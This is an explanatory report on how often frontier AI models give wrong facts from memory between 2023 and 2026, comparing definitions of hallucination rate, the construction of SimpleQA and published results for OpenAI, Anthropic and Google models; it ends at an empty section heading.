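# How often frontier AI models give wrong facts from memory, 2023–2026

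## Closed-book tests and the different meanings of "hallucination rate"

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer many factual questions from memory. Asked when a small Colombian town was founded, a model may give the right year, give a wrong one, or say that it does not know. The wrong answers are called hallucinations. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an essay by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, uses the word for cases in which a model confidently gives an untrue answer.

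Developers and independent testers publish hallucination rates for AI models, but these are easy to misread because the term can mean at least three different fractions. OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Researchers at Meta divide it by the number of questions the model tried to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, divides it by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The difference matters when judging whether models have become more truthful since 2023, because a model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more or by declining more often, and each fraction combines these two effects differently.

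### What a closed-book test isolates

In a closed-book test, the model answers a short question without a search engine, other tools or documents. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which quickly became the industry's standard test. It has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The questions are deliberately obscure, and a grader can check each reply quickly.

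A later Google experiment gives the best reason to test models without search. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the test and cut it to 1,000 questions. The best model they tried got 55% of them right without tools, but scores were near perfect with tools switched on. So any system that can look up the facts can find them, and closed-book scores differ because of how much each model stored during training. Haas and colleagues call this "parametric" factuality, after a model's parameters, the learned numbers that hold what it has retained.

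Most of that storing happens in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers train the model to behave as an assistant, which can also make it more or less ready to say "I don't know". Some models, called reasoning models, also learn to work through a problem at length before they reply. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reported that the company's first reasoning models left more questions unanswered than its ordinary ones did. OpenAI suggested, without testing the idea, that the extra thinking may help a model notice that it lacks the answer.

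Much of the published work on hallucination concerns models that misreport a text they were given, for example by adding a claim to a summary that the original report does not contain. A model can do this even on subjects where it answers closed-book questions correctly, so such questions would not expose the fault. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta researchers, therefore separates text that contradicts the user's material from text that departs from the model's training data. It also distinguishes hallucination from plain factual error. In its example, a model with training data ending in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. This distinction is sound but hard to apply, since outsiders rarely know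 what a model was trained on. SimpleQA instead checks whether answers are true. It mostly avoids the Olympics problem because Wei and colleagues admitted only questions that someone could already answer at the end of 2023.

Long answers need to be scored claim by claim. Bang and colleagues ask a model for at least a paragraph, use a second model to split the text into separate claims, and check each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 71% of the claims made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. On the same researchers' short questions, GPT-4o got 45% of its attempted answers wrong. These figures don't show that GPT-4o is more accurate in long answers, because only the long prompts avoided obscure pages. Wei and colleagues expressly left open whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long ones.

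The term has yet another meaning in tests that involve web search. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) covers AI agents that browse the web and cite what they find, and defines the hallucination rate as the share of tasks with an invalid citation or an unsupported answer. OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system tested, had a rate of 23%, and the others had 50% or more. *HalluHard* (2026) covers conversations of several turns about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, and its rates are not comparable with SimpleQA's. Web search cut the average rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, from 53.8% to 38.2%. On coding, however, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose slightly with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

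### Right, wrong and no answer

Closed-book tests grade every reply as correct, wrong or abstained. A language model does the grading by comparing the reply with a stored answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know" is an abstention, which they label "not attempted". A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored is wrong, no matter how much the model hedges the addition.

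Tests differ in which replies they count as wrong and which they count as abstentions. Suppose a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and replies that they are Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, without choosing. The original SimpleQA instructions count this reply as wrong, which raises the model's error rate. Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions to count a list of candidates without a choice as an abstention, which does not raise the error rate, because they wanted to be sure that listing guesses never earns a point.

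Artificial Analysis adds a fourth outcome in its test of specialist knowledge, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A reply gets partial marks if it is accurate but has the wrong level of detail. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partial and 28.0 is wrong. Jackson and colleagues also tell every model beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. This presumably produces more abstentions, which is another reason to be wary of comparing abstention rates from AA-Omniscience with those from other tests.

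How well a model judges when to abstain depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches its chance of being right. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 75% confidence in each, about 75 will be right. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to give a percentage confidence with each answer, and separately by asking the same question 100 times to see whether the most frequent answers were also the most likely to be correct. The models' confidence partly tracked their accuracy, but the percentages they gave were consistently too high. This overconfidence leads a model to answer questions it should have declined.

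### Six measures from four counts

Every measure in use is calculated from the same four counts: correct answers (*c*), partially correct answers (*p*), incorrect answers (*i*) and abstentions (*a*). Their total is *N*. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so *p* is zero for that test.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Error rate | i / N | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
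| Wrong share of attempts | i / (c + p + i) | Wrong answers as a share of the questions the model tried |
| AA hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | Wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | Harmonic mean of accuracy and the correct share of attempts, for tests without partial grades |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | Percentage correct minus percentage wrong |

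Almost every source reports accuracy. OpenAI usually uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate, though its wording can mislead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 75.0% for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI's essay on why models hallucinate shows that this is a share of all questions, since it splits o4-mini's results into 24% right, 75% wrong and 1% abstained. But the model card describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, so a reader could take the 75.0% as a share of attempts.

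Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of attempted answers that are wrong. On their short questions, the rate was 27% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and 45% for GPT-4o. Llama also declined 57% of the questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Bang and colleagues consider this a fault because they drew every question from Wikipedia pages that the models had presumably seen in training. Wei and colleagues and Haas and colleagues instead report the share of attempted answers that are correct, which they call "correct given attempted".

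The AA hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined to answer and those that earned a partial grade. The rate barely reflects how much the model knows. A model that never declines and never earns a partial grade has a rate of 100%, whether it knows 10% of the answers or 90%. The error rate equals the AA rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

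Wei and colleagues summarize their results with the F-score, as do Haas and colleagues. Wei and colleagues also point out a loophole in the formula, and thank the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai for the observation. A guess always raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% sure of it. The actual threshold is lower, at half the current F-score, because an extra attempt adds one to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and adds two to the numerator if it is right. For a model with an F-score of 30%, a guess with a 16% chance of being right raises the expected score.

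To close the loophole, Wei and colleagues suggested giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention, and a fixed deduction for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues set the deduction at one point and named the result the Omniscience Index, now called Net Score. With this deduction, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. With a deduction of nine points, it would have to be more than 90% likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

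Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also subtracts wrong answers from right ones, according to hugobowne's summary of one of the company's reports in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions alongside the net score. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more. This is possible because accuracy and the error rate can both rise when a model abstains less often.

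### Two models under six measures

The results that Haas and colleagues published with SimpleQA Verified show how much the hallucination rate depends on its definition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions, getting 19.2% of all questions right and 16.3% wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9%, getting 55.3% right and 43.6% wrong. The other measures can be calculated from these figures.

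| Measure on SimpleQA Verified | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.2% | 55.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Error rate | 16.3% | 43.6% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Wrong share of attempts | 45.9% | 44.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, narrowly |
| AA-style hallucination rate | 20.2% | 97.5% | Claude Opus 4 |
| F-score | 28.3% | 55.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Net score | +2.9 | +11.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

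Accurate figures from this table could be used to promote either model. Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 163 per thousand questions against 436, because it answered only a third of the questions. Nearly half of the answers it did give were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost three times as many questions correctly, but it rarely declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

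Which model scores higher depends on the deduction for a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads when the deduction is one point. The two models tie at about 1.3 points, and Opus 4 leads beyond that. But by then both totals are below zero, so a user for whom errors matter that much would do better with a model that declined every question. Neither model, working from memory on questions this obscure, was fit for work in which an error does much more harm than a correct answer does good.

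The AA-style rate produces the widest gap and can cause the worst misreading. More than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were right, but its rate of 97.5% could suggest that nearly all of them were false. The rate means that when Gemini did not give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article on a later OpenAI model, explains the measure well by giving the full fraction. It reports an AA hallucination rate of about 86% on version 1 of AA-Omniscience for a model that also had the highest accuracy on that test, 57% (at a slightly different setting). The technology news site The Decoder wrongly described the measure as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which would be 100% for any model that made a mistake.

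Artificial Analysis uses both accuracy and hallucination rate in its overall ranking. In version 5.0 of the company's composite index, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 counts for 10% of the total and a "non-hallucination rate" (100% minus the AA rate) counts for 5%. With the same weights, the two models above would almost tie, with Opus 4 a fraction ahead.

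The measures still rank models differently, even though models have improved. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest AA hallucination rate, at 4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54.

Scores depend on the questions as much as on the formula. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved from version 1 of the test to version 1.1, removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most models' net scores fell, although the models were no worse. The change from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified moved scores in different directions. Haas and colleagues found that the F-score of Claude Opus 4 was 4.0 points lower on the new set, while that of o4-mini was 2.9 points higher. A hallucination figure is therefore usable only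 when the measure, the test and the test's version are given, and this report gives all three for every figure from here on.

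## 2023 to 2024: from private tests to SimpleQA

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced large improvements in factuality, but each measured them on private questions, so outsiders could learn little from the figures. In October 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA with results for eight models, four of its own and four of Anthropic's. Anyone could now rerun the test and compare how often the two companies' models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained on the same questions.

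### GPT-4: one score for factuality

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5, its predecessor in ChatGPT, on nine internal factuality tests. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke errors, and they covered subjects such as history, science, code and business. A score of 100% meant that every answer agreed with an ideal human response. OpenAI's launch announcement described the same gain as 40%. The two figures are consistent if 40% is the relative gain, with GPT-3.5 getting a little under half of the answers right and GPT-4 about two-thirds.

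According to the report's system card, a document on the model's risks, OpenAI drew some of the questions from real-world material flagged as untrue, which it reviewed and corrected where it could. If the flags came mostly from people using ChatGPT, as seems likely, the test was partly a collection of the older model's known mistakes, and almost any successor would have looked better on it. OpenAI also used data from ChatGPT and other earlier models to train GPT-4 to hallucinate less. The training material may therefore have resembled the test, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI did not disclose how it had built its training data.

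The larger gap is that OpenAI reported only accuracy, which doesn't show why wrong answers became rarer. A model that scores 66% may have answered the other 34% of questions incorrectly, or it may have declined half of them. The system card presents the 19-point gain as an improvement at avoiding "open-domain" hallucinations, meaning false claims about the world made without any source text, but it doesn't count abstentions separately.

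OpenAI did publish results on one public test, TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with tempting false answers such as common sayings. GPT-4 scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training but far better after it. This suggests that the gain came more from teaching the model which answer to prefer than from giving it more facts. However, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked the post-training data for TruthfulQA questions, which weakens this evidence.

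The most lasting result in the report is that post-training made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate. OpenAI took part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each of the four options. It then sorted these probabilities into bands and checked how often the options in each band were correct. The average gap between the assigned probability and the share of correct options was 0.7 percentage points in the pretrained model and 7.4 after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so post-training had left the model's knowledge about the same.

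That finding is limited, because choosing among four given options is easier than producing a name or a date, and chatbot users never see the probabilities. Still, it was early evidence that a model may hold usable information about its own uncertainty, and that its developer's later training can damage that information.

### Claude 2.1 and Claude 3: counting admissions of ignorance

In November 2023, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* reported a "2x decrease in false statements" compared with Claude 2.0. The company had put together factual questions that probed known weaknesses of current models, and it scored wrong claims separately from admissions of uncertainty. For example, a model made a false statement if it said that Montero is the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, but not if it said it was unsure which city was fifth. Anthropic explained that the new model was much more likely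 to say it was unsure.

The announcement calls the question set large. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, which uses the same Bolivian example, says the test of recall from memory had 150 questions, many of them so hard that the company did not expect a model to answer them. With 150 questions, chance alone can move a measured rate by up to about eight points either way, so the test can detect a halving of a high error rate but not a small improvement. The announcement put the result under a heading about hallucination rates, but the appendix classes this test as "factual accuracy" and uses "hallucinations" for a different fault, such as summarizing a document that the user never supplied.

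According to the appendix, Claude 2.1 was not a new base model, so it presumably had much the same stock of facts from pretraining as Claude 2.0. If so, nearly all of the halving in false statements came from abstention rather than greater knowledge. That still benefited users, who would rather hear "I'm not sure" than the name of the wrong city.

Claude 3, released in March 2024, is a different case. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes three private sets of questions:

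- "100Q Hard" had 100 fairly obscure questions, such as why the Berkeley Bowl is called that.
- "Easy-Medium QA" had about 60 questions, such as who created Esperanto and when. All of Anthropic's models got nearly all of them right, and the company used the set to make sure that a model was not declining too many easy questions.
- "Multi-factual" had questions with several parts, for example when Harvey Mudd College was founded, who paid for it and when classes began.

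Anthropic recorded the percentages of correct, incorrect and unsure replies. A reply counted as unsure only if it answered no part of the question and did not contradict the stored answer. Anthropic still used these three categories for its closed-book tests in 2026.

On 100Q Hard, Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the new models, got 46.5% right, almost twice Claude 2.1's share, and a significantly smaller share wrong. On Multi-factual, it got 62.8% right, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and roughly half as many wrong. Declining more questions cannot raise the number of correct answers, so Opus must have been able to recall more facts or have declined fewer questions that it could answer correctly. The second explanation is plausible because Anthropic published an example of a question that Claude 2.1 declined and Opus answered correctly.

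The Multi-factual result is better evidence than the 100Q Hard result, because Anthropic chose the 100Q Hard questions to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 models, which biased the comparison against those models. It built the Multi-factual questions from quotations in articles, apparently without that filter, and the gain was still 19 points. Anthropic also noted that a model that often says it does not know will make fewer mistakes but will sometimes withhold a correct answer, a trade-off that recurs in all later results.

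### What outsiders could and could not check

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could read these questions in full, check the stored answers, regrade the replies or run a rival's model on them. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Anthropic compared Claude with older Claude models, so readers could not compare the two companies' results with each other. Developers have a good reason to keep test questions private, since published ones tend to end up in training data, but readers then have to trust the developer about the questions, answers and grading.

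*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Meta, published 18,171 questions generated from Wikipedia data and from databases of films, books and academic work. The team told each model to reply "unsure" when it was not confident, and counted correct, wrong and missing answers. ChatGPT graded the answers, and agreed with human judgement 98% of the time on a sample of 840.

GPT-4 got 30.9% of the questions right and 19.7% wrong, and did not answer the remaining 49.4%. ChatGPT, which here presumably means GPT-3.5, got 20.3% right and 14.1% wrong. GPT-4 answered more questions, but the share of its answers that were wrong was similar, at 39% compared with 41% for ChatGPT. It therefore gave more wrong answers in total, in the same year that OpenAI announced a large reduction in hallucinations. The two results do not conflict, because OpenAI had measured accuracy, and GPT-4's accuracy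 was higher here too.

Sun and colleagues also grouped their questions by the popularity of their subjects. GPT-4's error rate fell from 23.3% in the most popular group to 15.9% in the least popular, where it declined far more questions. Its accuracy fell much further, from 40.3% to 19.0%, so the share of its attempted answers that were wrong rose from 37% to 46%. Such errors can arise when two works share a title. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known later novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods.

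Error rates also depended on the instructions. In a hand check of 150 questions, removing the option to say "unsure" raised ChatGPT's error rate by 13 percentage points, although the model's knowledge had not changed. A developer could therefore change its hallucination rate considerably by rewording a prompt, and outsiders could not see this effect in a private test.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

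Older public tests of general knowledge, such as TriviaQA from 2017, had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. Wei and colleagues set out to make a hard test that was also easy to grade.

People hired as AI trainers browsed the web and wrote the questions for SimpleQA, each with an answer and a link to a supporting page. Each question had to be worded precisely enough to have only one answer, which should not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not acceptable, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are right, so a trainer had to ask for the city or the company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to specify the season.

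Next, the trainer looked at four replies to the question from OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer dropped the question and wrote another. For most of the work, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one version with GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier and the test more useful for small models.

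This filter explains why the scores are so low. A model that gets 40% on SimpleQA does not get 60% of ordinary factual questions wrong. The Decoder overlooked this in its article on the launch and published a correction two days later. The filter also complicates comparisons between developers, because questions that GPT models had missed may be harder for GPT models than for others. Wei and colleagues treated the Claude models' low scores as a rough check that the questions were hard for other developers' models too.

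A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The question stayed in only if the two answers matched, the second trainer agreed that it had a single, lasting answer, and the two trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. ChatGPT flagged questions that broke the rules, corrected grammar and checked whether the two answers matched.

To estimate how many faulty questions remained, Wei and colleagues gave a random 1,000 to a third trainer, who disagreed with the stored answer on 56. They reviewed these by hand and found that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected a good answer in 15 cases, the trainer had answered incompletely in seven, and the trainer had contradicted the cited source in six. The other 28 questions were faulty, which gives the published estimate of about 3%. Some were ambiguous, such as one that did not specify whether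 the distance between two cities was by road or by air. For others, sources disagreed, as with the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Others had two right answers, such as the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition (2014 and 2015).

An error of 3% hardly matters when the best model gets 43% right. It would matter for models near the top of the scale.

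The grader is a ChatGPT model given a page of rules and examples. Misspelled names count as correct. Numbers must be right to the last significant figure of the stored answer. For a paper with 120,000 citations, "115k" is correct, "113k" is wrong and "around 100k" counts as an abstention. Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader, but they read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades.

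The most common topics in the finished set are science and technology, politics and art. A third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so most of the facts were probably somewhere in every large model's training data. When a model fails a SimpleQA question, it is therefore more likely that it did not retain the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data. Because the set is large, chance moves a score by no more than about 1.5 points either way, compared with ten points for a set of 100 questions.

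### The launch results

The table shows the results Wei and colleagues published for all eight models. The share of attempts that were wrong and the net score are calculated from their counts.

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong share of attempts | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 53% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 61% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
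| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 56% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 61% | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 91% | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 89% | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | 77% | 9.2 | −13.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 79% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

All eight models gave more wrong answers than right ones. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, each model would have scored higher by declining every question. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest error rates, but they declined most questions and answered very few correctly.

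GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had opposite habits. GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and Claude 65%, and GPT-4o gave 61 wrong answers per hundred questions against Claude's 36. Yet their F-scores are only 3.4 points apart. The F-score averages accuracy with the correct share of attempts, and each model was ahead on one of the two: GPT-4o on accuracy, by 38.2% to 28.9%, and Claude on the correct share of attempts, by 44.5% to 38.6%. (The published table has 38.0% for GPT-4o, which does not match its own counts.)

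The F-score is lenient towards guessing. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered a further 34% of the questions and got 27% of those right, its results would have matched GPT-4o's. Nearly three in four of the extra answers would have been false, but its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 38.4, because at that level any guess with more than about an 18% chance of being right raises the score. Its net score would have fallen from −7.2 to −22.6. Both models were unreliable, and Claude was the safer choice for someone who couldn't easily check each answer, though someone who could might still have preferred GPT-4o, which produced nine more correct answers per hundred questions.

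Comparing models from the same developer gives a better indication of where improvements came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than four months after Claude 3 Sonnet, answered five times as many questions correctly. It also answered nearly twice as many incorrectly, because it abstained on only 35% of questions, compared with 75% for the older model. The error rate alone therefore makes the newer model look worse, but the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 77% to 56%.

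OpenAI's first reasoning models, by contrast, had lower error rates. o1-preview's error rate was 12.7 points lower than GPT-4o's. About a third of that reduction matches a 4.5-point gain in correct answers, and the rest matches an 8.2-point gain in abstentions. o1-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o-mini but also slightly fewer right ones, so its improvement came entirely from abstaining more often.

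There are reasons to be cautious about the o1 figures. OpenAI (2024) used SimpleQA in its *OpenAI o1 System Card* seven weeks before releasing the test, and reported a hallucination rate of 44% for o1-preview, not 48.1%. The company warned that exact numbers could shift with system updates and settings, which may explain the difference. The system card also records anecdotal feedback that the o1 models hallucinated more than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the opposite of the test result. Some testers who looked for faults in o1-preview before its release thought its more detailed answers could make its errors more persuasive.

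Another result in the same document fits poorly with OpenAI's suggestion that reasoning helps a model recognize what it does not know. Some questions on a test of social bias leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown." GPT-4o gave that answer 97% of the time and o1-preview only 63%. The higher abstention rate of o1-preview on SimpleQA therefore did not come from a general tendency to say when it doesn't know.

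Other developers soon adopted the test. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses SimpleQA to measure the factual knowledge stored in a model's parameters.

### Two ways to measure confidence

Wei and colleagues ran their two calibration experiments on the four OpenAI models.

In the first, they sorted the answers into 15 bands by stated confidence and calculated the accuracy in each. All four models were overconfident, but o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

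In the second experiment, Wei and colleagues measured confidence without asking the models to state it. They asked each question 100 times, using a setting that lets replies vary, and recorded how often the most common answer came up. A model that gives the same date 90 times out of 100 is in effect confident of it, while one whose most common answer comes up only 15 times is close to guessing. For all four models, answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so answers it gave about 60% of the time were right about 60% of the time.

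Wei and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if the text matched, so a date written in two formats would have counted as two answers. That lowers the measured frequency and could make the models look less overconfident than they were. Even so, it probably doesn't account for the contrast between the experiments. How often o1-preview repeated an answer was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, while the percentages it stated were too high. As with GPT-4 before post-training, the model contained better information about its uncertainty than its answers gave the user. Asking every question 100 times is far too expensive for a chatbot, but the result meant that a developer could, in principle, train a model to decline many of the questions it was about to get wrong, without teaching it any new facts.

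## February 2025: GPT-4.5 and the case for larger pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. It was a large test of the other way to reduce wrong answers, which is to give a model more facts instead of teaching it to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest chat model up to then and as a step in scaling up "unsupervised learning", which here means pretraining. OpenAI used more computing power and data than before, and also changed the model's design and training process. Unlike o1 and o3-mini, the company's reasoning models of the time, GPT-4.5 replied without first working through the question at length.

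OpenAI (2025) said in GPT-4.5's system card that scaling pretraining makes a model's picture of the world more accurate and lowers its hallucination rate. GPT-4.5's error rate on SimpleQA was far below GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 hardly ever declined a question, so the whole improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

### Why more pretraining should add rare facts

The fact that Paris is the capital of France appears on thousands of pages in a model's training text, but the founding year of a small sports club may appear on only two or three. Whether the model remembers that year depends on how often it appears and how large the model is.

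In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) explains why a model needs room to store facts. A model can't work out a founding year the way it can work out the product of two numbers, so it has to store the year. Even if it can tell that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, picking the right one of about 500 years takes about nine bits of information. Li cites earlier experiments suggesting that models store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Each such fact therefore takes up at least a few parameters, and better reasoning doesn't remove the need for them.

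*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same limit to interference between stored facts. A model holds more facts than it has separate directions in which to store them, so the facts overlap, and recalling one also brings up noise from the others. Facts that appear often in the training text leave a signal strong enough to stand out from this noise. In a larger model the facts overlap less, so the weaker signals of rarer facts become usable too. The paper presents this as an account that fits its data, not as a proven mechanism. If the account is right, a larger model should improve little on famous facts and much more on fairly obscure ones, which are the kind SimpleQA tests.

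### The launch results

The table combines the SimpleQA results in the launch post with the PersonQA results in the system card. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers from the total.

| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained | PersonQA correct | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% | 78% | 19% | 3% |
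| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% | – | – | – |

GPT-4.5 declined to answer about 17 SimpleQA questions (0.4%), and GPT-4o declined almost as rarely. GPT-4o's error rate in the launch post is one point higher than in the SimpleQA paper, apparently because the post counts its few abstentions as wrong. Since both models answered nearly every question, each additional right answer meant one fewer wrong answer. GPT-4.5 gave about 1,050 more right answers than GPT-4o, and its net score was +25.4, compared with −23.6 for GPT-4o.

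More surprisingly, GPT-4.5 gave fewer wrong answers than o1 (37 per hundred questions, compared with 44), even though it declined far fewer. Someone who wanted to avoid errors would have done better with GPT-4.5 because it answered more questions correctly.

OpenAI's figures for the older models are slightly different in *simple-evals*, its public collection of test code and scores. *simple-evals* lists o1 at 42.6% on SimpleQA, o3-mini at 13.4%, and three versions of GPT-4o between 38.8% and 40.1%. GPT-4.5 scores 62.5% there too, at least 22 points above GPT-4o.

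The system card doesn't specify whether the PersonQA hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones. The table treats it as a share of all questions, as on SimpleQA, but the choice barely affects GPT-4.5's abstention rate, which is 3% or 4%. Two months later, in the system card for its next reasoning models, OpenAI changed o1's figures to an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with GPT-4.5's 19%. With these figures, GPT-4.5 still has a large lead over o1 in accuracy but loses its one-point advantage in hallucination rate.

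### The evidence that scale was the cause

The result most likely reflects the facts GPT-4.5 had stored and its ability to retrieve them. Long reasoning cannot explain it, because GPT-4.5 did none, and neither can a change in willingness to answer, because GPT-4o already attempted nearly every question. Newer training data would not have helped much, since SimpleQA contains only questions that someone could answer by the end of 2023. Post-training is unlikely to have added a thousand names and dates, and it had left GPT-4's exam scores about the same.

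OpenAI's other models strengthen the case for larger pretraining. In April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 with two smaller versions, mini and nano. The next table compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini with three earlier models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix bugs in real software; and SimpleQA. The scores come from *simple-evals* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

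| Model | MMLU | SWE-bench Verified | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 90.8% | 38.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 54.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.5% | 23.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 85.7% | 33.2% | 38.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.9% | 49.3% | 13.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-4o on the exam but answered less than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. o3-mini was far better than GPT-4o at fixing software but also fell far behind it on SimpleQA. OpenAI had evidently found ways to make small models good at exams and programming, but those methods did not teach them obscure facts. GPT-4.1, released after GPT-4.5 and trained on more recent material than GPT-4o, scored only about three points higher than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. GPT-4.5 stands out only in the SimpleQA column, as one would expect if its main advantage was size.

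Abstention doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and its mini version. When either model failed to get one of the hardest questions in Li's own test right, it gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time rather than abstaining.

### Other explanations for the gain

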